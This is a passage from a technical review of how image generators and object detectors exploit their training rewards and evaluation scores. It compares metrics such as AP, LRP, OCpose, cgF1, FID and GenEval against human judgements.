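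Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, report a similar divergence for image generators. Under Flow-GRPO, the score used for training rose while a second, "gold" score fell continuously, and the pictures lost variety, detail, quality and agreement with the prompt. The team, several of whom also co-wrote the Flow-GRPO paper, then changed the cap on updates. With this change, the training score reached a similar level while the gold score stayed stable, so part of the damage came from the training procedure and not from the reward alone.

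Hong and colleagues compared rewards of different kinds. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small text-to-image model, for about 3,000 steps on each of these:

- HPS, a preference score;
- GDino, which uses an object detector to check for the requested objects;
- ORM, a language model with vision that judges whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and GDino together.

Training on GDino or ORM raised the score used for training but lowered the scores for preference, aesthetics and image quality. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and meaning, and the run collapsed shortly after step 1,200. PickScore, which was not used for training, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate gains.

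Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the two prompt-matching rewards led to simple scenes built around a central object. All the rewards led to structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see why training did not remove these errors, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible artefacts. A useful reward model should score the clean picture higher.

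| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. The score misses these errors even before any optimisation, so training can make them more common. ArtifactReward's lead is unsurprising because the team created it themselves, tuning a vision-language model's instructions on about 200 generated images.

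Results on WISE, a benchmark that rates consistency, realism and aesthetics, complicate this account. A weak generator can apparently improve overall while still learning to exploit its reward. Training on HPS alone raised Janus-Pro's realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and its aesthetics from 0.38 to 0.61. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism further, to 0.58, but lowered aesthetics to 0.55.

Flow-GRPO's results were mostly favourable. With the penalty in place, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow instructions about objects, colours and positions. Its accuracy on GenEval, an automatic test of such instructions, rose from 63% to 95%. In a separate run, accuracy in drawing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. Four scores for image quality and preference, which the team had not trained on, did not fall.

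They also trained on PickScore without the penalty. Image quality again did not decline, but the pictures for a given prompt lost their variety. Scoring one picture at a time will miss this loss, so teams also need to compare several pictures made from the same prompt.

### Drift away from realistic images

Han and colleagues propose a geometric cause for reward hacking. Images that look real occupy only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Preference training should move a generator towards the better parts of this region, but it can also push the generator outside it, which they call manifold drift.

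They studied a method called FlowDPO, which learns from a fixed set of picture pairs instead of scoring new pictures during training. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\text{error on the preferred picture} - \text{error on the rejected picture}$$

The error here measures how badly the generator predicts the path from noise to that picture. Squared error has no upper limit, so the generator can keep lowering the loss by getting worse at rejected pictures, and nothing in the term for those pictures keeps its output close to realistic ones.

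A small experiment shows the drift. The team trained a generator to produce points on a curved surface in three dimensions, then marked two bumps as preferred and a dip between them as undesirable. With the weakest restraint, FlowDPO put 92% of its points over or under the preferred areas, but none were within 0.15 units of the surface. With a restraint 100 times stronger, 88% of the points stayed on the surface, but only 43% reached the preferred areas.

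For the test on images, Han's team used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium again. They generated 64 pictures for each of 1,000 prompts and used a text-recognition program to measure how accurately the requested words appeared. They trained on one preferred and one rejected picture per prompt, then computed three scores they had not used to choose the pairs.

| Version | Text accuracy (trained) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
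|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with drift penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| Training on preferred pictures only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

Plain FlowDPO improved text accuracy but lowered all three held-out scores. The same happened with a second generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, where text accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.83 and HPSv3 fell from 9.07 to 7.88. The team's remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term that ties the generator to the preferred pictures. It has the best average gain across the four scores, but that average includes the score used in training. Training on preferred pictures alone did better on every held-out score but improved text accuracy less.

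The damage also depended on guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. The table uses a guidance of 4.5. At 2.0, FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93, HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18 and UniReward from 2.78 to 2.97, and only GenEval fell, from 0.53 to 0.49. The starting model is much weaker at 2.0, so it had more room to improve. Reporting only the results at 2.0 could have made the same training look like a success.

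One of the paper's authors compared pictures for 30 prompts, generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality, and found its text accuracy about as good as that of the alternatives. This is thin evidence, because it comes from a single judge with a stake in the outcome. The researchers also saw noticeably worse pictures from FlowDPO with the drift penalty, although its held-out scores had hardly changed. Either the scores did not reflect a real drop in quality, or the researchers judged a competing method too harshly.

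Manifold drift is a plausible cause, but the experiment on images does not establish it, because it measured scores and preferences, not distance from the manifold. The paper proves that any update with a component perpendicular to the manifold leaves it, but does not claim that every FlowDPO update does so.

### Whether gains carry over to other scores

In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) tested how far an improvement on one preference score extends to others. They left the generator, SDXL, unchanged and trained a small network to predict a picture's HPSv2 score from the prompt and the starting noise. For each of 100 prompts, their best predictor picked the noise sample it predicted would score highest out of 100. They compared the resulting picture with an ordinary one.

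The selected picture scored higher on HPSv2 for 58 prompts, on HPSv3 for 61, on PickScore for 56 and on ImageReward for 43. It scored higher on all four for only 16 prompts. If selection had no effect, the selected picture would score higher on each measure for about 50 prompts, give or take 5, so most of these differences are close to chance. The optimisation was very mild, and even the score used for selection improved for only slightly more than half of the prompts.

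The selection conflicted with ImageReward scores under all three predictors that Kim and Mills tried, but this was not a general result. When they trained the same kind of predictor on PickScore, SDXL's average ImageReward rose from 0.58 to 0.64.

They conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore make better training targets than ImageReward because gains on them carry over more often. But scores can agree because they share a weakness, and HPSv2 and PickScore are both based on CLIP. HPSv3 has a different base, though, and it agreed with them too. The comparison didn't include human judgements, so it can't show which score was right. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", ImageReward gave its lowest score to a picture that correctly showed four dogs, and PickScore gave its highest to one that showed three.

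### A gain that people confirmed

Z-Reward is the strongest case for training on predicted preference. Annotators scored pictures from 1 to 5, in half points, for agreement with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Each level came with 15 to 20 example pictures. Jin and colleagues first trained a large vision-language model to reason about a picture and produce a distribution of scores, then trained a smaller one to predict that distribution directly. The smaller model ordered 88.6% of held-out pairs as people did, and 98.0% of the pairs whose human scores differed by more than half a point.

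The team then optimised a text-to-image generator with direct gradients from this model. All four predicted scores rose over 10,000 iterations. To check the result, professional annotators compared pictures from the generator before and after training for 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The team computed

$$\text{net preference} = \frac{G - B}{G + S + B}$$

where G, S and B count the prompts on which the new picture was better, about the same or worse. The result was 41.3%. This doesn't mean that 41.3% of the pictures improved. For example, 60% better, 21.3% the same and 18.7% worse would give that figure.

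A gain of this size in a blind comparison is good evidence that the training improved the images people saw. It also counts against the claim that direct gradients inevitably lead to reward hacking, especially as the update rule in the paper contains no drift penalty. The study does not show whether people's preference would have peaked and then fallen with further training. Because annotators saw only one picture from each version, they could also have missed a loss of variety.

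### What separates success from failure

A reward that covers more qualities leaves fewer for training to sacrifice. Han and colleagues chose text accuracy because it ignores everything except the letters, which makes hacking easy to observe. Z-Reward covers four qualities, including the physical plausibility that many older scores seem to miss. Jin's team did not train the same generator on a narrower reward, so we don't know how much the breadth contributed. Han's team points out that a reward that judges the whole picture can also conceal drift, because the pictures still look good while the generator moves away from its starting point.

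The evidence for the drift penalty is more direct, since several teams trained with and without it. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a penalty with β = 0.01 significantly improved most of the scores that a GenEval-trained model was not trained on. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that with several rewards at once, β = 0.001 reduced early hacking of the secondary rewards and improved the final result on GenEval2, a newer version of the test. The right β varies with the generator, the reward and how each program scales the two terms, so a value from one paper is only a starting point for another.

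Early stopping limits the damage by ending training before the pictures deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* criticises it for not addressing the cause. Liu and colleagues found that it is no substitute for the penalty. With a well-chosen β, their penalised generator eventually matched the reward of the unpenalised version without losing image quality, though training took longer. Early stopping also requires a signal for when to stop. A team that picks the checkpoint with the best held-out score has selected on that score, so it needs fresh human judgements or another score to assess the result.

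A held-out score is more informative when it is more independent of the reward. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026), a review of research on image generators, warns that the scores used for training and evaluation may share assumptions, so both can improve without any benefit to users. For example, *Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports no sign of excessive hacking in its GenEval-trained model and cites a rise in CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. GenEval also tests agreement with the prompt, so the rise makes a general collapse unlikely but is little evidence against distorted limbs or garish colours. For other rewards, the paper compares the trained score with the variety of the pictures and finds the trade-off no worse than that of earlier methods, though those methods may already have reduced variety themselves.

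## Experiments on detection scores

Researchers can test AP on a trained detector by changing only which detections they keep, then comparing the score with what a user would see. The AP formula guarantees that adding boxes at the bottom of the ranking never lowers the score, but experiments are needed to measure how much real detectors gain from these boxes and how many false detections come with the gain.

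### Lowering the threshold

For *Probabilistic Object Detection*, Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) ran several detectors on COCO's 5,000 validation images. They scored each detector twice, once without the detections below a confidence of 0.5 and once without those below 0.05. Three of the results were:

| Detector | mAP at 0.5 | mAP at 0.05 | False detections at 0.5 | False detections at 0.05 |
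|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-300 | 15.0 | 19.3 | 4,746 | 324,067 |
| YOLOv3 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 7,728 | 50,074 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNeXt) | 37.4 | 39.0 | 20,444 | 130,009 |

At the lower threshold, SSD-300 returned about 65 false boxes per image instead of one. It also missed 40% of objects instead of 76%, so part of its gain in mAP reflected better detection. YOLOv3's mAP barely rose, while its false detections increased more than sixfold. These counts treat even a poorly fitting box as correct, so AP's stricter rule would produce more false detections.

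The effect is just as large in pose estimation, where a model marks the joints and other keypoints of each person in a picture. In *Multi-Person Pose Estimation Evaluation Using Optimal Transportation and Improved Pose Matching*, Moriki, Taketsugu and Ukita (2026) lowered one pose estimator's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0. AP rose from 0.785 to 0.842, but false poses rose from 564 to 33,383.

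In a test of human preference, 36 participants compared poses that a model called CID returned for 100 randomly chosen COCO images. The only difference was the threshold, which was either the default of 0.01 or 0.04. Participants preferred the poses from the higher threshold in 83.3% of the comparisons, even though raising it lowered mAP from 0.694 to 0.668.

The test used only one model, which predicted poses rather than boxes. Moriki and colleagues had picked the threshold of 0.04 because it gave the best value of their own new score, OCpose. Comparing two thresholds cannot establish their conclusion that OCpose agrees with human preference better than other scores do, since any score that counts false detections might also have been better at 0.04. The participants were also judging pictures with nothing at stake if the model missed someone, whereas a rescue team might prefer the cluttered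 output.

### Duplicates and wrong names

Many of the extra detections are near-copies of a correct one. Detectors usually propose several boxes for each object, then apply non-maximum suppression, which removes boxes that overlap a more confident one. If the suppression is lenient, the copies remain with low confidence.

Hall and colleagues tested how duplicate boxes affect mAP by simulating a detector that draws perfect boxes and repeats them. With one object in one image, mAP stayed at 100% however many copies they added, because the first box had already found the only object. They then repeated every box across the COCO validation images, all with full confidence. With two boxes per object, half the detections are false, so one would expect an mAP of about 50%. The actual score was slightly higher, and much higher on a subset of 100 images.

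The cause is interpolation, which counts only the best precision at each level of recall. If the list runs hit, copy, hit, copy, hit, the third hit comes after only two copies, so the precision there is 3/5 instead of 1/2. This difference matters more when a class has few objects. When Hall and colleagues gave the copies a confidence of 90% and the originals 100%, mAP was perfect for any number of copies.

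Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond mAP*, looked for the same behaviour in real models for instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. They call the extra detections hedged predictions because the model outputs several guesses for one object. Some are copies with slightly different outlines. Others have the right outline but the wrong class, as when a model labels the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. Suppression usually works within one class at a time, so it doesn't remove detections with the wrong class.

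To isolate the copies, they made artificial pictures of ten identical nails, some partly hidden behind others. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall at one operating point:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A model called SOLOv2 had an AP of 96.9 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but its F1 was only 0.47. If it found all ten nails in a picture, that F1 would mean it also drew about 23 false outlines. It would then count about 33 nails instead of ten, which makes it useless for counting despite its high AP.

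Jena and colleagues then added a stricter clean-up. It checks each detection against a separate map that assigns every pixel to a class, and pixels assigned to one detection cannot be reused by later ones. On the nails, F1 rose to 0.99 and AP to 98.0. On ordinary photographs from a smaller version of COCO, the stricter clean-up raised the F1 of their version of SOLOv2 from 17.9 to 36.1 compared with the lenient one. But AP fell from 28.2 to 26.4, so a team choosing by AP would have kept the lenient clean-up.

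Published designs contain similar choices. SoftNMS, a lenient form of suppression, by default keeps detections with a confidence as low as 0.001. Jena and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.01 and still found that SoftNMS added 286 false detections and only five correct ones compared with ordinary suppression, in the case they plotted. DETR, a detector that makes a fixed number of proposals per image, labels many of them as background. The DETR paper reports that replacing "background" with the next most likely class raised mAP by 2 points. With this change, the detector outputs 100 detections for every image, however many objects it contains.

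Jena and colleagues consider most of these choices inadvertent. Designers kept the choices that raised AP, which made the lists of detections worse. This fits Goodhart's law operating through selection. The damage is easier to undo than in an image generator because the network still ranks its better detections first. A user can therefore remove much of the clutter by raising the confidence threshold.

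To measure hedging directly, Jena and colleagues define two errors. The naming error matches each detection to the true object it overlaps most, ignoring the class, and then counts the wrong names:

$$\text{NE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \#\{\text{detections matched to object } i \text{ with the wrong class}\}$$

N is the number of true objects. The duplicate confusion error looks at overlapping detections of the same class:

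$$\text{DC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\tau_j\, c_{ij}}{\tau_i}$$

Here m is the number of detections and τ is a detection's confidence. The link c<sub>ij</sub> is zero if no chain of overlapping detections connects i and j. Otherwise, we take the lowest confidence in each chain that connects them, and the link is the highest of these values. Two overlapping detections with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 have a link of 0.3. They contribute 0.3 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.3/0.3 = 0.9, so the error is 0.5. The error is only useful alongside other scores, because the calculation does not use the ground truth and a model that returns no detections gets a perfect 0.

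These are results on COCO for models with the same backbone network (ResNet-101):

| Model | AP | F1 | Wrong names per object | Duplicate confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryInst | 41.0 | 19.9 | 2.64 | 10.9 |
| SOLOv2 | 39.0 | 21.6 | 1.05 | 63.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 38.6 | 41.7 | 0.56 | 62.6 |
| SOLOv2 with stricter clean-up | 37.4 | 45.9 | 0.57 | 1.9 |

QueryInst had the highest AP and the lowest F1. Its duplicate confusion was much lower than Mask R-CNN's, so wrong class labels probably explain more of its low F1 than duplicates do. The F1 values are so low that they must have been computed on nearly all the models' detections, including those a user would normally discard. The table therefore shows how cluttered the default outputs are, but not whether QueryInst would be worse than Mask R-CNN if each ran at its own best threshold.

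AP is easier to exploit when there are many categories. Dave, Dollár and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021), which Jena and colleagues cite, that adding nonsensical predictions could raise the score. A lucky guess helps most in a rare category, because mAP gives every category equal weight. If a category has only one object in the test set, a correct guess ranked second raises its AP from 0 to 0.5. In a category with 1,000 objects, one more correct guess adds at most 0.001.

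Under the usual cap on detections per image, detections of rare categories compete for places with those of common ones. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Dave's team found that this cap puts rare categories at a disadvantage and proposed fixed AP, which limits the number of detections per category instead. Oksuz and colleagues object that the result still depends on the limit chosen.

### Scores that count false detections

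The LRP error of Oksuz and colleagues is one such score. Its full formula, with the penalty for loose boxes, is

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{1}{N_{TP}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_{TP}} \frac{1-\text{IoU}_i}{1-\tau} + N_{FP} + N_{FN}\right)$$

In this formula, τ is the minimum IoU for a box to count as correct, usually 0.5. A perfect box adds 0, a box that barely qualifies adds almost 1, and a box with an IoU of 0.67 adds 0.33/0.5, or 0.66.

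The threshold with the lowest error can serve as the operating point. In the earlier example of a hit, a hit, a miss and a hit for four true objects, the whole list has an error of 0.4 if every box fits perfectly, which is better than the 2/4 = 0.5 from keeping only the first two detections. If the last hit has an IoU of only 0.67, keeping everything gives (0.67 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.53, so stopping after two is better. Oksuz and colleagues advise finding a separate threshold for each class. Their formula gives a false detection the same weight as a missed object, which would suit tumour detection poorly, but they allow users to change the weights.

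Hall and colleagues object that this approach can hide false detections. In their test with 90% copies, the optimal LRP error is perfect, as mAP is, because a threshold above 0.9 removes every copy. They argue that a robot cannot search for the best threshold while it is working. Its engineers can set one beforehand using similar images, but the objection still holds if conditions change afterwards.

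OCpose has no threshold of its own and counts everything the model returns. It uses optimal transport, a method of pairing two sets at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing detected pose i with true pose j is

$$C(i,j) = 1 - \text{OKS}(i,j)$$

where OKS, object keypoint similarity, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the keypoints lie closer together. Each unpaired detection and each missed person costs 1. The score is the average cost over all pairs, counting the unpaired ones:

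$$\text{OCpose} = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Pi} C(i,j)$$

Suppose a picture shows three people, and a model finds them with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but also adds one false pose. The score is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.4. Four more false poses would raise it to 5.6/8 = 0.7, however low the model's confidence in them. COCO gives some people only an outline or marks them as part of a crowd. Moriki and colleagues match detections to those areas too, so that a model is not penalized for finding a real person in the background.

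Meta replaced AP in the main evaluation of SAM 3, a model that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in an image. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *SAM 3*. First, their benchmark contains 207,000 different phrases, and an average over phrases is mostly noise when most phrases appear only once in the test data. Second, AP does not measure whether confidences are meaningful, so models with a high AP "can be difficult to use in practice". The researchers therefore discard every prediction with a confidence of 0.5 or less before scoring.

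They did not simply switch to F1, because F1 gives a model no credit for correctly returning nothing when the object is absent. Their score, called classification-gated F1 or cgF1, multiplies two parts:

$$\text{cgF}_1 = 100 \times \text{pmF}_1 \times \text{IL\_MCC}$$

The part called pmF1 measures the outlines. It is F1 over all the image–phrase pairs in which the object is present, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. IL_MCC measures whether the model knows that the object is there at all. It is the Matthews correlation coefficient, computed from yes-or-no answers for whole images:

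$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The MCC is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for guessing, and negative for answers worse than chance. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs contain the object, and a model returns an outline for 18 of them and for 8 of the other 80. Then TP = 18, FN = 2, FP = 8 and TN = 72, which gives an MCC of 0.73. With a pmF1 of 0.70, cgF1 is about 51. A model that outlines something for every phrase gets an MCC of 0 by the usual convention, and so a cgF1 of 0.

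Carion's team trained versions of the model with different numbers of hard negatives, which are plausible phrases for objects that are not in the picture. Going from none to 30 per image raised IL_MCC, the second part of the score, from 0.44 to 0.68, while pmF1, which measures the outlines, rose only from 62.4% to 62.8%. A score for outlines alone would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

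Changing the score can also reverse a ranking. Carion and colleagues report both AP and cgF1 for boxes on LVIS, a dataset with around a thousand classes. A version of the detector OWLv2 had an AP of 45.5 and a cgF1 of 30.2, while LLMDet-L had an AP of 42.0 and a cgF1 of 39.3. OWLv2 is better by AP, but LLMDet-L is much better for someone who must run one detector at one threshold. This version of OWLv2 was partly trained on LVIS, which may have helped its AP but does not explain why it scores lower on cgF1.

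### Misleading prompts for SAM 3

On the main image test of its own benchmark, SAM 3 reached a cgF1 of 54.1, more than double the best earlier system's score and about three quarters of the estimated human level of 72.8. Liang, Wang and colleagues tested the same model in *From Pixels to Concepts* (May 2026), using phrases chosen to mislead it. They started with photographs in which objects were outlined and had an image generator change one aspect of the object or its surroundings. Each edited picture came with a correct phrase and a tempting wrong one. Human reviewers cut the 48,423 edited pictures to 2,146, keeping a picture only if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

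The edits came in three types:

| Type of edit | Example (correct phrase / wrong phrase) | SAM 3's cgF1 | IL_MCC | Wrong phrases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | suitcase with a giraffe pattern (suitcase / giraffe) | 53.0 | 0.78 | 10.3% |
| Surroundings | teddy bear in snow (teddy bear / polar bear) | 61.4 | 0.86 | 7.9% |
| Material | airplane made of cloud (cloud / real airplane) | −10.5 | −0.24 | 66.3% |

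SAM 3 scored about as well on misleading patterns and surroundings as on the original benchmark, but it failed on changes of material. It accepted the wrong phrase for two thirds of the pictures with changed materials, and the negative correlation implies that it accepted the correct phrase for only about 42%.

The model's pmF1 over the whole test was 65.4%, almost the same as the 65.9% on the original benchmark, so its outlines were about as accurate as before. When it accepted a wrong phrase, it nearly always outlined the edited object. Liang and colleagues used the same cgF1 formula as Carion's team, so the formula was not the problem. The original benchmark contained many phrases for absent objects, but evidently too few of this kind to expose the weakness.

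The overall cgF1 of 38.5 is not directly comparable with 54.1, because half the phrases in the new test are wrong, compared with 84% in the original, and that proportion affects the correlation. The material edits are also the most debatable. A photograph of a dove carved from crystal does show a dove in the everyday sense, and the test relies on words such as "living" or "real" to make the phrase wrong. SAM 3 is designed for simple noun phrases, not for reasoning about what a thing is made of. Adding a language model, GPT-5.5, to check its answers lowered the share of wrong phrases accepted after material edits from 66.3% to 29.2%, but raised the share accepted after changes to the surroundings from 7.9% to 12.0%.

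Testing with a new set of phrases revealed a gap in the benchmark, but the results are not evidence of Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that training for a high cgF1 made SAM 3 worse at recognising materials.

### When to compare detectors without a threshold

There is still a good case for AP because it depends only on the order of a model's detections, so it can compare models whose confidence scores are on different scales. A score of 0.3 from one network may mean the same as 0.03 from another. In tests by Moriki and colleagues, the best threshold on COCO was 0.04 for CID and 0.45 for another model, RTMO. At a common threshold of 0.3, CID would probably lose many correct poses and look worse than it is. Although Jena and colleagues criticize AP, they also approve of its heavier penalty for mistakes near the top of the ranking.

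The results that Moriki and colleagues present against mAP support this defence once one separates the models from their thresholds:

| Model | mAP at default threshold | OCpose at default threshold | OCpose at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUCTD | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.292 |
| ViTPose | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.285 |
| HRNet | 0.763 | 0.802 | 0.288 |
| RTMO | 0.724 | 0.621 | 0.381 |
| CID | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.403 |

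At the default thresholds, the two models with the lowest mAP have the best (lowest) OCpose. But the other three models ran with a threshold of 0, so they returned every prediction. When each model runs at its own best threshold, the same two models come last on OCpose, as they do on mAP, and the other three are almost level. On CrowdPose, a dataset of crowded scenes, mAP and OCpose with tuned thresholds rank three models in the same order. In these comparisons, mAP was a good guide for choosing a model, though a poor one for setting its threshold.

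Hall and colleagues' score, PDQ, counts every false detection and is designed for detectors that output an uncertainty estimate for the position of each box. In their data, mAP and PDQ rank the five conventional detectors identically at a threshold of 0.5. But a detector that does output uncertainty estimates has one of the lowest mAP values and a higher PDQ than all five. Hall and colleagues therefore offer PDQ as a complement to mAP, not a replacement.

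AP is therefore a reasonable score for researchers comparing networks whose users will set their own thresholds. It suits buyers less well if the product has a fixed threshold, or if it must use one threshold for thousands of categories that nobody can tune one by one. AP has a weakness even for researchers because it averages precision over every level of recall, including levels at which no one would run the detector. If two precision–recall curves cross, the detector with the larger area under its curve may have lower precision at the recall a hospital needs.

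Someone still has to pick the threshold, and conformal methods offer a way to do so with a statistical guarantee. The user first names an acceptable error, for example that the detector may miss on average at most 10% of the objects in an image. The user then runs the detector on n labelled calibration images that played no part in training and calculates the average share of missed objects, R̂(t), at each threshold t. The method selects the highest threshold that satisfies

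$$\frac{n\,\hat{R}(t) + 1}{n+1} \leq 0.10$$

The added 1 treats the next image as if the detector will miss everything in it, which makes up for the limited number of calibration images. With 99 images the measured share of misses must be at most 9.1%, and with 999 images at most 9.9%. Lowering the threshold never increases the misses, so the average share of misses for a new image stays within 10%.

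The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, so moving a camera to a different street requires a new calibration. It also applies to the average over many images, not to any particular image. A weak detector can meet it by returning very many boxes, because the guarantee does not limit false detections. Two detectors with the same guarantee can therefore produce very different numbers of false detections, and a buyer should compare those numbers.

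## Comparing image scores with human ratings

An image score that responds correctly to blur and noise may still rank image generators differently than people do. Researchers check this by collecting human ratings and comparing the two rankings. The result depends on what they ask, whom they ask and how they calculate agreement.

### How people rate images

In an opinion test, participants give each picture a mark, usually from 1 to 5, and the average is the picture's mean opinion score. Two people who judge a picture to be equally good may still give it different marks, and the other pictures in the test affect everyone's marks.

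Pairwise tests ask people to choose between two images. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) showed paid online workers two generators' pictures for the same prompt and asked, "Which image displays best what is mentioned in the text?" It separately asked which was more realistic "regardless of the text". With a single question, an attractive picture could win even if it didn't match the prompt. The drawback of pairwise tests is the number of comparisons, since 13 generators make 78 pairs.

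In a real-or-fake test, people see one picture at a time and say whether it is a photograph or a generated image. The generator's score measures only realism. It is the share of wrong answers, which is 50% if people can only guess. Researchers test every generator against the same real photographs, so they can add new generators later without repeating the old tests.

### How to calculate agreement

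Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n systems:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Kendall's τ has the same range.

An image score can correlate highly with human ratings overall and still be wrong about the best systems. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether pictures from eight generators matched the prompts of the GenEval test.

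| Generator | Correct according to people | Correct according to GenEval | Rank by people | Rank by GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 3 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 6 | 6 |
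| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 7 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 8 | 8 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. GenEval puts 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order. But two of its three mistakes are among the top three generators, and for those three alone ρ is −0.5. Ranking Gemini and Qwen-Image in the wrong order matters little, because people rated them almost equally. Ranking Bagel above Gemini matters more, because people found Gemini's pictures correct 5.4 percentage points more often. The overall correlation is high mostly because the weak generators are easy to tell apart, but a developer usually wants to choose among the strong ones.

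### Sharp pictures with a worse PSNR

Super-resolution was an early and clear case of scores conflicting with human ratings. In 2017 Christian Ledig and colleagues compared a network trained to minimise squared error with SRGAN, a version trained to produce convincing detail. The first had the higher PSNR, but people gave SRGAN's sharper pictures higher opinion scores. To account for this conflict, the organisers of the 2018 PIRM challenge grouped super-resolution methods by squared error and ranked the methods within each group by a no-reference score, so sharp methods no longer had to beat blurry ones on PSNR.

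Blau and Michaeli proved that there is a trade-off between accuracy and realism, so the conflict would exist even if nobody had optimised PSNR. People who prefer a sharp picture may also not know whether its details were in the original.

### Diffusion models and FID

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested whether people could tell real images from the output of 41 generators. The generators were trained on four datasets: 13 on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the faces of FFHQ, and 8 on a collection of bedroom photographs. The team recruited 1,036 people, with at least 25 for each generator. Each participant judged 40 practice pictures and then 200 test pictures, half of them real, with no time limit. The program told participants after every answer whether they were right. The test produced about 207,000 answers, making it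 the largest study of its kind that the team knew of.

Diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, fooled people most often on every dataset except the faces, where they did about as well as GANs and transformers. FID often ranked GANs ahead of diffusion models. Except on CIFAR-10, the team found no strong correlation between people's error rates and any common score computed on Inception features.

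That last finding should be interpreted cautiously because each dataset had few generators. Stein and colleagues called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.5 in absolute value and statistically significant. With eight generators, only a correlation above about 0.7 is significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship between FID and realism. There is firmer evidence that people judged some types of generator more realistic than others, because those differences were significant on all four datasets.

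FID also rewards variety, which a real-or-fake test doesn't measure, so diffusion models might have had worse FIDs because their images were less varied. To check this, Stein and colleagues measured the variety of images within each ImageNet class. The GAN GigaGAN was much further from the variety of real photographs than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID. A lack of variety in the diffusion models therefore does not explain why FID and human ratings disagree.

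The study's data cannot show whether FID was always a poor proxy for realism or became one because researchers selected for it. For each generator, the team used the version and settings with the lowest FID, so all 41 had already been selected to some extent by FID. GAN researchers had also been competing on FID for years. Testing Goodhart's law would require human ratings of the versions that the developers rejected.

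### DINOv2 features as a replacement

Stein and colleagues compared nine feature extractors and proposed keeping the Fréchet formula but replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. With the same features, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance behind KID ranked generators almost identically, so the features mattered more than the formula. Distances based on DINOv2 agreed much better with people's error rates than those based on Inception-v3, as did distances based on large versions of CLIP and MAE. The team chose DINOv2 partly because heat maps suggested that it responds to the whole scene as well as the main object.

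The proposal has two weaknesses. The DINOv2 distance favours realism over variety, and a diffusion model that the team had set to produce less varied pictures still scored very well. The team also used the same ratings to choose DINOv2 from nine candidates and to support that choice, so its agreement with people is probably slightly overstated, and fresh ratings would test it better.

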